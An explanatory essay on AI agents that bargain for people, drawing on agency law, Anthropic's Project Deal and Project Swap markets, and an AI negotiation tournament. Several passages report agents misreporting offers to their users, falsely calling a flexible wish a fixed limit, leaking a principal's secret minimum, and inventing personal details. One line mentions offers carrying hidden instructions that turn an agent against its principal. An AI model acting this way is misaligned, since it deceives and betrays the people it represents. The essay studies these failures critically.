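# Personal AI agents as advocates and how conflicts are settled when every side has one

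## What a representative does and the ways a conflict can be settled

A personal AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that acts for one person. It sends messages, makes offers and accepts terms without waiting for approval of each step. Companies already sell such agents to consumers, mostly to dispute bills and make bookings. The shop, landlord or insurer they deal with increasingly has an agent too. The two agents then handle the sale or dispute, and the people they act for learn the result afterward.

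Lawyers, brokers and union officials represented people long before software did, and they raised familiar worries. A good representative may win at the expense of someone who has a bad one, and two good ones may cancel each other out, so that both clients pay fees and gain nothing. Representatives may also cooperate with each other at their clients' expense, or put their own interests first. AI agents revive these worries because almost anyone can afford one. Most of the vocabulary comes from economics and law, and the sale of a second-hand bicycle is enough to explain it.

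### The bicycle

A woman wants to sell a used bicycle, and a man wants to buy one. While she is at work and he is at the dentist, her AI agent and his exchange a dozen messages and agree on $60.

The two owners are the principals, the people being represented. The agents are their representatives, a term that also covers lawyers and brokers. An owner's mandate is what they have authorised their agent to do, including any limits. Hers might be "sell it this week, for cash, and not below $40". Her reservation price, the worst price at which she would still rather trade than walk away, is $40, and his is $80.

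Any price between $40 and $80 leaves both the buyer and the seller better off. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard notation, in which the item is worth *v* to the buyer and *c* to the seller. If they trade at price *p*, the buyer gains *v − p* and the seller gains *p − c*. These add up to *v − c*, the surplus, which is $40 here whatever the price. At $55 the seller gets $15 of it and the buyer gets $25. At $65 the shares swap, so the higher price only moves $10 from the buyer to the seller.

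Unlike haggling over the price, arranging delivery can increase the surplus. Suppose he has no way to fetch the bicycle and would pay $15 extra to have it brought, while she would put the trouble of the detour at $5. A representative that thinks to ask about delivery can raise the surplus by $10, to $50. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a paper on AI agents that bargain for firms, distinguishes creating value from transferring it to the other side, and both from destroying it through delay or by accepting a deal worse than no deal.

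Deng and colleagues ran into something close to that last failure. Their early agents sometimes treated the minimum price as a target, and the researchers had to state repeatedly in the instructions that the minimum was absolute. With that fixed, agents built on Gemini 1.0 Ultra, now a very old model, traded in the vast majority of cases where a trade made sense. The average price differed from the midpoint by no more than about 9 percent of the surplus, which for the bicycle would be about $3.50 either side of $60. Both sides used the same model, so a price near the midpoint is roughly what one would expect from evenly matched representatives.

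A party's reservation price usually comes from its outside option, meaning what it gets if there is no agreement. Negotiation teachers call this the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The seller's minimum might be $40 because a bicycle shop would pay her that much. If a neighbour now offers $55, her minimum rises to $55 and the midpoint of the range moves from $60 to $67.50, although nobody has bargained any better. Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, quotes the merger lawyer Martin Lipton, who put the value of bringing in another bidder early at around 50 percent and the value of extra skill at the end at 1 or 2 percent. This is one lawyer's impression of company takeovers, not a measurement, but it suggests that an agent that writes to forty possible buyers could be worth more than one that haggles skilfully with the first.

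If the seller would not accept less than $90 and the buyer would not pay that much, they cannot make a deal unless one of them changes their limit. *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT teaching note by Rowe, calls this a negative bargaining range. A representative that closes a sale anyway harms the buyer or the seller.

### Whose act is it?

Thomas Hobbes worked out much of the logic of mandates in 1651, in the chapter of *Leviathan* called *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*. He calls the person who performs an act for somebody else the actor, and the person who owns the act the author. An agreement the actor makes with authority binds the author "no less than if he had made it himself", but only within the limits of the commission. Anyone who deals with an actor without knowing the extent of that authority does so at their own risk. If the actor only pretended to have authority,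 the agreement binds the actor alone.

So if the seller's agent accepts $35, Hobbes would let the seller keep the bicycle and send the buyer to collect from the agent. That makes sense when the agent is human. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an agent who is told to spend at most $100 on a courier and spends $150. If the overspend falls outside the agent's authority, the agent owes the difference. But software has no money, so the buyer could not collect from it. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), points out that the Restatement of Agency, a standard summary of American agency law, treats computer programs "at present" as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. That suggests the software's owner is responsible for the $35 deal, but Kolt also cites scholars who think the law should treat capable AI agents more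 like human ones.

A mandate also never covers every situation. Human agents have implied authority to do what they can reasonably take the job to require, but software has difficulty judging what is reasonable. Riedl and Desai mention a real shopping agent that paid $31.43, with taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs, which few people would think to forbid in advance. Small differences in wording also matter. In Deng and colleagues' tests, telling the agent that it was busy and wanted to close quickly was enough to shift the price.

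A tight mandate can be an advantage in bargaining, because "I'm not authorised to go below $60" is hard to argue with, especially when it is true. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, a theoretical paper about a seller who hires an intermediary, treats this kind of commitment as one of two purposes of the intermediary's contract. The other is to keep the intermediary working in the seller's interest.

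AI agents sometimes tell the other side that a limit is fixed when the person they represent has not said so. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used 11,200 simulated negotiations, including a bicycle sale, to compare agents that had only written instructions with agents that could also consult a user, played by another AI model. Agents presented a flexible wish as a fixed limit in about 3 percent of runs without a user and 17 percent with one. In one run, the user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable. The tactic had almost no relation to how much the agent's side earned.

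### The principal-agent problem

The seller receives $60 but does not know whether the buyer would have paid $75, or whether her agent tried to get more. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The representative has information that the principal lacks and may have other interests, and checking every step would defeat the purpose of delegating. Kolt stresses that the principal cannot easily judge the agent's ability beforehand or its performance afterwards.

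An agent can serve someone else's interests without breaking any instruction. In Riedl and Desai's hypothetical, a user asks for an item at under $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and at $450. The agent buys the $450 one because its maker has an arrangement with that seller. The purchase follows the user's instruction, and the user never learns of the cheaper offer. Cases like this are why agency law adds a duty of loyalty to its rules about authority. A representative must put the principal's interest above its own, and an AI agent would also have to put it above its maker's.

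Companies that make AI agents openly keep a say in how the agents behave. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, lists Claude's principals as Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and the users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, although users keep some protections that a business cannot switch off. The document also covers cases where Claude negotiates for one person against another AI agent, possibly another Claude. Claude should then be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. Someone who sells a bicycle using such an agent in a company's app therefore shares the agent with two other principals, whose aims may differ from hers. This does not prove that the agent is disloyal, but it does have to consider instructions other than hers.

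An agent can be disloyal without any motive. Developers train chat models to help whoever is talking to them, and in a negotiation that is the opponent. Li and Shi (2026) illustrate this with a used car sale in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* The seller asks $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and tells the agent to keep the lower figure secret. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent reveals the $12,000 figure. The buyer then makes a final offer of $11,500, and the agent accepts it and tells the buyer that the seller seems pretty motivated.

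The obvious cure, an agent that refuses to disclose anything, has its own cost. Li and Shi tested 13 models, and the three worst failed in more than half of the cases, mainly because they refused reasonable requests from their own principal. Nine others failed in about a fifth or less. (Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that disputes bills, so the problem is also the company's business.)

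Pan and colleagues found that when a user was present, agents gave that user false or incomplete information about the negotiation in about 13 percent of runs on average, for example reporting an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. The rate ranged from 1.3 percent to 46 percent depending on the model. Since the misreporting earned the agents' side nothing, Pan and colleagues regard it as a malfunction more than a strategy. The user in these tests could not see the messages between the agents, and a real owner who relies on the agent's summary would be no more able to notice the errors.

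### When both sides pay for a better agent

Each owner gains $20 in the earlier example of a $60 sale, but either could buy a better agent for $3. If only one does, the price moves by $10 in that owner's favour. If both do, the price stays at $60. The table shows each owner's gain after paying for the agent, with the seller's first.

| | Buyer keeps the basic agent | Buyer pays for the better agent |
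|---|---|---|
| **Seller keeps the basic agent** | $20, $20 | $10, $27 |
| **Seller pays for the better agent** | $27, $10 | $17, $17 |

If the buyer keeps the basic agent, the seller ends up with $27 by paying for a better one, instead of $20. If the buyer pays, she ends up with $17 by paying too, instead of $10. She is $7 better off paying either way, and the same is true for the buyer, so both pay and each ends up with $3 less than if neither had.

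This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells the usual story, in which a prosecutor questions two robbers separately. Whatever the other does, each robber does better by confessing, yet both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation are usually credited with the game; in early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times. For the argument to hold, each player needs to know only their own payoffs.

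Spending by both sides that largely cancels out in this way is an arms race, and there is evidence on whether hiring lawyers amounts to one. The table doesn't prove anything about the real world, because its conclusion depends on what I put in. Three things could change that conclusion.

Besides pushing the price, better agents might find deals that weaker ones miss. If it takes two good agents to discover the delivery deal, the owners have another $10 to share and each finishes with $22 after the fee, so both are better off paying than not paying. The size of the fee also matters. At 30 cents, the temptation to buy the better agent is stronger but the waste is trivial, though it could grow again if someone sells an even better agent for $3. The players might also meet again, and in a repeated game each can reward or punish what the other did before, which is why Flood and Dresher's colleagues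 did not simply defect a hundred times.

The dilemma also assumes that both owners can pay. If he can and she cannot, they stay in the cell of the table where he has $27 and she has $10. Their combined total is higher there than when both pay, because only one fee is wasted, but she is worse off.

### Five ways to end it

A week after the sale the gears fail, and the buyer wants $30 back.

The two sides can bargain. A representative has the most discretion here, because it can choose what to disclose, when to concede and which extra terms to propose, such as a repair instead of a refund. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978), argues that nobody can test a bargain for rationality apart from the interests of the people who made it. If a farmer with too many potatoes trades some for another farmer's onions, it is enough that the trade suits them both.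 The drawback is that a bargain also faces no further test when it results from one side having the better agent. Sometimes the two sides bring in a mediator, a neutral party who helps them find an agreement.

Either side can also walk away. A representative affects this mainly beforehand, by improving its principal's outside option or correctly judging how good that option is. Sebenius adds that a side can refuse an offer and keep talking, and that this may be its best alternative. An agent that can keep writing all week at no cost makes this easier for its principal.

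Or the buyer can go to a small-claims court, where a third party rules. Fuller distinguishes adjudication by how the parties take part. They are guaranteed a chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments, and the decision must then be justifiable by reason. A representative can change what the judge reads by finding the receipt, citing the right rule and leaving out the weak argument, but it cannot trade concessions with the judge. Fuller also thought some problems unfit for courts because every part depends on every other. His example is dividing a collection of paintings left to two museums in equal shares, where a museum that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more. Setting prices for a whole economy is the same problem on a much larger scale.

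Some conflicts are settled by a vote. Residents of an apartment block can vote on whether to allow bicycles in the hallway, and the result needs no justification beyond the fact that more people wanted it. A representative can cast its principal's vote and try to persuade the others. Fuller notes that an effective campaigner may matter far more than one ballot, but only the ballot is guaranteed. Hobbes allowed one representative to act for many people, each of whom is responsible for what it does within the limits they set, and held that the majority of an assembly of representatives speaks for the whole assembly. Skill at haggling helps little with either voting or persuading, but the agent has to know what its principal wants.

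The last possibility is that the website where the bicycle was listed refunds any buyer who reports a fault within 14 days and charges the seller. No one bargains or hears arguments. Fuller's nearest category is managerial direction, in which someone in charge decides. An agent can file the claim on time and in the right form, or take its principal's business to another site. Otherwise it can only lobby whoever writes the rules. The physicist Andrea Baronchelli thinks power will concentrate in arrangements like this. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) uses Hobbes's terms to argue that each bargain between two agents has an author, but the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of such bargains do not. It predicts a few platforms that govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. This is a recent forecast, but it raises the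 practical question of whether a person harmed by the outcome of any such arrangement can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

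## What a stronger agent was worth in Anthropic's employee markets

The imaginary bicycle sold for $60 because the seller and the buyer had equally good agents. Anthropic has tested what happens when there is a quality gap, meaning one side's agent is better than the other's. The items its employees put up for sale included a real bicycle.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 among 69 employees in the San Francisco office. They sold each other things they no longer wanted, such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, and Claude agents did all the bargaining. In September 2026 the company published a second experiment, in which employees swapped books.

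### How the first market worked

Each participant talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into their agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads first. One employee, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and got one. Each agent had $100 to spend. Participants later received a gift card for $100 plus what their agent had earned, minus what it had spent.

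The agents traded in a Slack channel, where they got turns at random. On its turn, an agent could list an item, bid on someone else's or close a deal. The agents wrote in ordinary language, with no fixed procedure for making offers. Nobody could intervene once trading had started, and the agents never asked their principals to approve a price. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

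Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The participants did not know that the models differed or which run would count. The run that counted was one of the all-Opus ones. Afterwards, the participants brought in the goods and handed them over.

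That run produced 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Across all four runs, the median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05.

### The price of a weaker agent

Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed runs, so it could compare the same person, with the same belongings and instructions, under Opus and under Haiku. The table shows the main differences. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

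| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price when the seller has Opus | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when the buyer has Opus | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The two price estimates come from a regression on all 782 sales in the four runs. Leaving out the error term, it has the form

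price = item's baseline + run's baseline + $2.68 (if the seller has Opus) − $2.45 (if the buyer has Opus).

The regression gives each item its own baseline, so it compares prices for the same item. A simpler check gives a similar result. In the mixed runs, Opus agents and Haiku agents each sold the same 44 items once, and the Opus agents' prices were $3.64 higher on average.

$2.68 is about 13 percent of the mean price and 22 percent of the median. The mean is the fairer comparison because the $2.68 is an average that includes the expensive items. The average participant made between five and six deals, roughly half of them purchases, so a Haiku user lost about $14 on prices over the whole market. The loss from the two missing deals may have been larger. They equal over a third of the average participant's total, although nobody knows how much each would have been worth to the people involved.

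The two price effects almost cancel out, as in an arms race. If only the seller upgrades from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by $2.68. If the buyer then upgrades too, it falls by $2.45, leaving it 23 cents above where it started. The regression assumes that the two effects add up, which may not be quite true.

Some of the advantage may have come from finding better buyers rather than from haggling. The regression uses only completed sales, and Anthropic warns that it would overstate the model's effect if Opus agents had looked for better opportunities. A lab-grown ruby shows how this could work. The Opus agent asked for $60, several buyers bid against each other, and the ruby sold for $65. The Haiku agent asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The opening prices account for $20 of the $30 difference, and competition between bidders accounts for some of the rest. This fits quite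 well with Martin Lipton's remark about company takeovers that another bidder matters far more than negotiating skill late in the deal.

The real bicycle was a broken folding one, about ten years old. In an all-Opus run, Rowan's agent advertised for a bike of any kind and said it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked for $75. Rowan's agent pointed out that the tyres and the latch needed work and offered $55, and they settled on $65. In another run, Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. The Opus seller did well, but Rowan's agent had also disclosed its budget before anyone named a price. Rowan's agent ran on Opus too, so the stronger model can still make elementary mistakes.

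In Anthropic's results, prices averaged $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than double the regression's estimate of the effect of the buyer's model. Much of the gap probably reflects which items happened to sell in each pairing, since these are plain averages over different collections of goods.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Some participants had asked for this in their interviews ("negotiate hard and lowball at first"), while others wanted their colleagues to think of them as nice. Items from the aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also asked for about $26 more. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than the others, which could also easily be chance.

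This is weaker evidence than the comparison of models, because participants chose their own instructions, and people who want a tough agent may also own different things or set different limits. Anthropic notes that the result is somewhat in tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that the way people prompt their agents affects performance. Agents ignoring their instructions does not seem to be the explanation, since the cowboy stayed faithfully in character.

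### Why the losers did not notice

Before telling participants which run was real, Anthropic asked them to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. These averages give no sign that Haiku's users felt cheated, though they don't prove that every deal looked fair, since a 1 and a 7 also average 4.

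A person who sees only one deal could easily miss the loss. If a weak agent sold the imaginary bicycle for $48 instead of $60, its owner would still be $8 better off than if she had kept it, and the agent would have obeyed its instructions. Baronchelli's explanation for the survey result is that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got.

The participants in Project Deal had more information than people have in ordinary life. For the survey, Anthropic showed them the results of all four runs and asked them to rank the four bundles of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked the Haiku bundle higher.

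The bundles contained different things, which may explain most of this. Someone who got a lamp they love in the Haiku run might reasonably prefer it to saving $14. In that case, the 11 cared about something that prices don't measure and weren't overlooking a loss.

The sample is also small, at 28 people, so at least 20 would have to prefer their Opus bundle for the usual test to rule out chance. Even if 70 percent of all such users preferred Opus, a sample this size would fail to show it about half the time. The ranking is therefore consistent with nobody noticing a difference, or with a fair number of people noticing one. The fairness ratings are better evidence that the quality gap went unnoticed.

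People would not necessarily learn from experience that their agent was poor, either. Anthropic needed 782 sales, with each item compared against itself, to detect a difference of $2.68. A person who sells three things a year could use a poor agent for decades without noticing. Comparison is easier for standard goods, because anyone can look up what a new toaster costs elsewhere. It is hardest for one-of-a-kind things, such as a used bicycle, a salary or the settlement of a complaint, which are also what people bargain over most.

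This complicates the arms race, because the example of two bicycle owners who each pay $3 for a better agent assumes they know what it will earn them. If they cannot tell from their own deals, they have to rely on published tests, reputation or advertising. Some will not bother to upgrade, and others may pay extra for an agent that is no better. A company could also sell a weak agent for years without losing customers over bad deals. Anthropic concludes more generally that if such gaps arise in real markets, the people on the losing end might not realise it.

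Project Deal compared Opus with Haiku, but nobody bargained for themselves, so the experiment shows what people lost by having the weaker agent, not whether they lost anything by using an agent at all. Someone whose ruby would otherwise have stayed in a drawer did fine selling it for $35. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe the choice to use an agent as a trade between the quality of decisions and the effort saved. On a $12 item, many people would give up $2.50 to avoid an evening of messages. When Anthropic asked participants whether they would pay for such a service, 46 percent said yes.

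Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who studies negotiations between AI agents, thinks strong models could give bargaining skill to people who could never afford a representative. But if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources, the gap in bargaining power could grow. Project Deal used a coin toss to decide who got Haiku, whereas in a real market the subscription price would probably decide, and the same people would get the weaker agent every time.

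### Trading books

Project Deal measured prices well, but it had no independent record of what each person wanted. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) added one. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and had an agent trade the book for something to read over the summer. Colliander (2026) puts the number of participants at 201 in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news article on the experiment.

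Each participant also ranked ten books. For scoring, Anthropic compared this ranking, pair by pair, with the order in which the agent would have put the same books knowing only the chat. Suppose a reader ranks a thriller first, a history second and a cookbook third, while the agent ranks the thriller first, the cookbook second and the history third. The agent matches the reader on two of the three pairs, because it correctly puts the thriller above both other books but wrongly puts the cookbook above the history.

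Ten books make 45 pairs. The agents matched their principals on 61 percent, or about 27 of them. Random guessing would match 22 or 23, so the chat added about five. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be. A perfect score is probably out of reach, since a reader who ranked the same ten books again a week later might well order a few of them differently.

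The 61 percent figure allows a rough estimate of how often trades help both sides. Suppose two agents swap books because each believes its principal will prefer the other's book, and each belief independently has a 61 percent chance of being right. Both principals would be better off in about 37 percent of swaps, one would gain and the other lose in 48 percent, and both would be worse off in 15 percent. Real agents should do better because they can look for swaps where the preference seems strong, but negotiating skill can't fix a swap based on a wrong guess about what a principal likes.

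Anthropic found much the same in an employee market. The agents traded well, and the market fell short of what was possible mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented.

Participants did not choose their agents' instructions this time. Colliander reports that half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to make sure everyone got a book they liked. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. This improves considerably on Project Deal's four runs, because a single market depends a lot on who happens to meet whom first, and dozens of repetitions average out much of that luck.

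The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving an agent from Haiku to Opus had an effect six times as large, about 0.12. In both experiments, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions, and the result of the second does not depend on what kind of person asks for a tough agent. Project Swap does not show that the model matters more than knowing the reader, since this result compares the model with the instructions. Part of Opus's advantage could have come from understanding the chat better.

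The instruction effect was small, which is good news for anyone who wants considerate agents. Some of the cooperative agents deliberately accepted books lower on their principal's list so that every agent could bring one home, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Someone with a strict view of loyalty would object, since the principal who received the less welcome book had not necessarily agreed to be generous. On average, though, the generosity lowered the result for an agent's own principal by only about 0.02. That figure comes from a market among colleagues, and a ruthless agent might gain more, or less, if every other agent were ruthless too.

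### Where the value goes

With the two markets, we can distinguish between losses that look alike to the person who suffers them. Selling the ruby for $35 instead of $65 is a bargaining loss, which only moves $30 from the seller to the buyer.

A different kind of failure in Project Deal destroyed surplus because an agent knew too little about its principal. One participant arrived at the exchange to find that his agent had bought him the exact model of snowboard he already owned. Anthropic was right to be impressed that Claude had formed such an accurate picture of his taste from a short interview, but the agent did not know about the snowboard he had. A second one would have been little use to him even at a bargain price, and a colleague without one might have wanted it.

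Agents can also invent things to fill gaps in their knowledge. An employee in Project Deal offered a free day with her dog. While arranging the visit, another participant's agent apologised for its slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place and had "a whole conversation-starting chair situation now". Anthropic thinks Claude had slipped into playing a person on the internet. The outing went ahead and the invention harmed nobody, but a made-up detail about a tenant's income or a patient's symptoms could do serious damage.

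Bad matching can also cause losses, even when every agent bargains well and knows its principal perfectly. Suppose Ana has a thriller and wants a history, Ben has the history and wants poems, and Cara has the poems and wants the thriller. No two of them can make a swap that both would like, but a three-way trade would please everyone. An agent could bring about the same result by accepting a book its principal doesn't want and trading it on, but it would have to plan ahead and risk getting stuck with the book. A central program that knew everyone's preferences could give each person the book they want.

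The difference affects whether stronger agents benefit everyone or only their own principals. Extra or better-matched trades benefit the market as a whole. The two additional deals per Opus user may not be such a gain, because in a mixed market an Opus agent can take a deal from a Haiku agent by reaching the buyer first, which leaves the total number of deals unchanged.

The deal counts give no sign that a stronger model for everyone made the market much busier, as we would expect if Opus agents found many trades that Haiku agents miss. The all-Opus run that counted produced 186 deals, while the other three runs averaged 199, though one of those three was also all-Opus. The number of deals is also only a loose guide to how much people benefited. A market with fewer deals can still have better ones, and one of the 186 was for the ping-pong balls, which an agent bought as a present for itself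 after its principal had told it to.

Each kind of loss calls for a different remedy. A better model helps with bargaining, and a central matching system could help with three-way trades. An agent that knows too little about its principal needs a longer interview, or needs to ask before it commits. But Pan and colleagues found that agents with a user to consult sometimes misreported the negotiation to that user. Colliander, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic is considering how often an agent should check with its principal during a negotiation. The company has also explored having the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and rules. That would make the mandate clearer, but the user could still forget to mention a relevant fact, such as already owning a snowboard.

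The pairwise score suggests another safeguard, a test of whether the agent has understood its client. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers propose that AI agents may need such a test, as well as certification like that of human brokers. In a simple version, the agent could predict the user's choices between a dozen pairs of options before it trades, and the user could correct it. People can check these predictions for themselves, unlike the quality of a bargain, because they know which book they would rather read.

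### How far the results carry

All the participants worked for Anthropic, which makes the agents, and those in Project Deal had volunteered. They were probably more at ease with AI than most people, and better at telling it what they wanted. They were also trading with colleagues they would see the next day, so a seller's agent had less to gain from bargaining hard than it might have against a stranger or a company. The weak effect of aggressive instructions may therefore not hold elsewhere. Michelle Vaccaro's much larger set of negotiations between AI agents is a better guide to tactics.

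Every agent was also a Claude model, and agents from the same family may share habits, such as splitting the difference, that keep prices close together. Agents from rival companies might not share those habits. The $2.68 figure is also specific to Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic has released stronger models since Project Deal. The gap could shrink if even the cheapest models become good enough at bargaining, or persist if the best models improve just as quickly.

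The stakes were also low. Few people would study a $12 deal closely, and they might look harder at the terms of a lease or a job. But a 13 percent difference would also matter far more on a salary than on a paperback. Neither experiment involved large sums, so it is unknown whether the percentage would stay the same at that scale.

The most serious limit is probably that nobody was trying to cheat. The weak agent that sold a bicycle for too little was still dealing with a buyer who wanted a bicycle. Anthropic says that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and it expects that companies with something to gain might design their offers to catch an agent's attention or hide instructions in them that make it act against its principal. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*, which simulated a market with AI agents on both sides, suggests what can happen in rougher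 conditions. Leading models did well for their users in ideal settings, but their performance fell as the market grew. The study also found manipulation and a bias towards whoever was fastest.

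## Which tactics win when AI agents negotiate with each other

Anthropic's employees gained more from a better model than from telling their agents to bargain hard. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of instructions alone in a tournament of 180,098 negotiations, with every agent using the same model. Warm agents did better than cold ones, mainly because fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal.

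### How the tournament worked

The 278 entrants came from more than 40 countries. Each wrote instructions for an agent and could test them in practice sales of a used lamp. An opening round, over the price of a used table, showed entrants how their agents compared with the rest. They then had five days to revise their instructions, which they could also test on a practice lease. The organisers warned them not to fit the instructions too closely to the practice cases, and the same instructions had to work for both a landlord and a tenant.

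In the final, 197 agents negotiated in three scenarios: the price of a used chair, a lease and an employment contract. In each scenario, every agent met every other agent twice, once on each side, which made 38,612 (197 × 196) negotiations about the chair alone.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers began each agent's prompt with an instruction to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation, because they wanted the entrant's text that followed to determine how it behaved. In Project Deal, by contrast, Anthropic varied the model.

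Vaccaro and colleagues scored the agents on four measures. One was value claimed, which is what an agent won for its own side. In the chair negotiation, this was the difference between the price and the agent's outside option. The lease and job negotiations covered several terms, each worth a certain number of points to each side. An agent could earn up to 3,500 points, and it got 500 if the talks failed.

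Value created is the sum of the two sides' points. It can grow because the sides care about different terms. Suppose a tenant badly needs to move in on the first of the month and a landlord badly wants a two-year lease. If each gives way on the term they care less about, both do better than if they met halfway on both terms. Negotiation researchers call this logrolling.

The other two scores were the number of messages, where fewer was better, and the impression the agent left, which the opposing agent rated in a questionnaire about fairness, the relationship, the process and the result. When Vaccaro and colleagues had an AI fill in the same questionnaire for people who had already answered it about their own negotiations, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.58, which is decent but too low to treat them as interchangeable.

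### Why warm agents did better

Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and again for dominance, since an agent can be high in both. Warmth meant being friendly and taking an interest in the other side's needs, while dominance meant pressing one's own interests firmly.

Each extra point of warmth was associated with 4.52 more points for the agent across all the lease negotiations, but with 1.79 fewer among those that ended in a lease. Warm agents signed more leases, on slightly worse terms. The table applies Vaccaro and colleagues' two regressions to a cold agent and a warm one, both with a dominance of 50.

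| | Warmth 20 | Warmth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that end in a lease | 53% | 68% |
| Agent's points from a signed lease | 2,815 | 2,708 |
| Agent's average, counting 500 for each failure | 1,726 | 1,998 |

The warm agent gives up 107 points on every lease but still comes out 271 points ahead, because failing to reach a deal loses so many points. If walking away had been worth about 2,300 points instead of 500, the two agents would have tied, assuming they behaved the same way. Warmth therefore helps most when an agent's own side has a poor outside option. But it may matter less when the other party has very poor alternatives, as Jared Curhan, an MIT negotiation professor who worked on the tournament, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Such a party may keep negotiating however badly the agent treats it.

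MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two entries that illustrate the difference. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value, the one thing it was built to do. "Therapist 2.0" was told to put rapport above everything and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal, so its warmth had little to do with generosity. It did well at both building rapport and claiming value.

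In the transcripts, warm agents asked more questions, thanked the other side more often and used more positive language, all of which were associated with reaching a deal. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and long conversations more often ended without a deal.

Warmth did not raise the joint value of the deals agents reached, though. An agreed employment contract was nearly always worth close to 4,300 points to the two sides combined, so the value agents created in this tournament depended mostly on whether they reached a deal.

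More dominant agents tended to do better when price was the only issue. In the chair negotiations, agents that scored 60 points higher on dominance gained about $3.60 more, compared with an average of $27.64. *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* found a similar pattern among people haggling over a price: a tough and firm style did better than a warm one when the first offers were the same.

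The tournament's main weakness as evidence is that nobody assigned the styles at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other respects. Warmth and dominance together account for only about 1 percent of the variation between lease negotiations, so they poorly predict the result of any single one. Over hundreds of negotiations, the effect becomes considerable. The 271 points exceed the typical spread between agents' averages, which was 208.

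The entrants seem to have drawn the opposite lesson. After seeing the first results, the 157 people who took part in both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant, on average. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that competitive pressure caused the change. The share of negotiations in which agents agreed on a price fell from 75 percent for the table to 68 percent for the chair. The harder tone may have contributed to the drop, although the two sales differed in other ways.

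The organisers modelled the event on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments around 1980, in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and the "nice" ones did best. The comparison is loose because Axelrod's programs played many rounds against the same opponent, which could return their niceness in later rounds. Vaccaro's agents had no memory of earlier meetings, and a warm agent gained only because the other side stayed to finish the current deal.

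The overall winner, NegoMate, owed much of its success to preparation. Before each negotiation, it worked out its goals, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. Negotiation textbooks recommend this, but few people would do it for nearly 400 negotiations in a row. Many current models reason before they answer by default, so instructing an agent to prepare would probably give it a smaller advantage today.

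### Why ruthlessness cost less in Anthropic's markets

In Project Swap, ruthless agents did very slightly better than cooperative ones. In Anthropic's earlier market, Project Deal, asking for a tough agent had no clear effect.

Part of the explanation is probably how much an agent lost when a negotiation failed. A tournament agent faced one opponent, and if the talks broke down it got its 500 points or nothing. An agent in Anthropic's markets could turn to dozens of other participants, so annoying one of them did it little harm.

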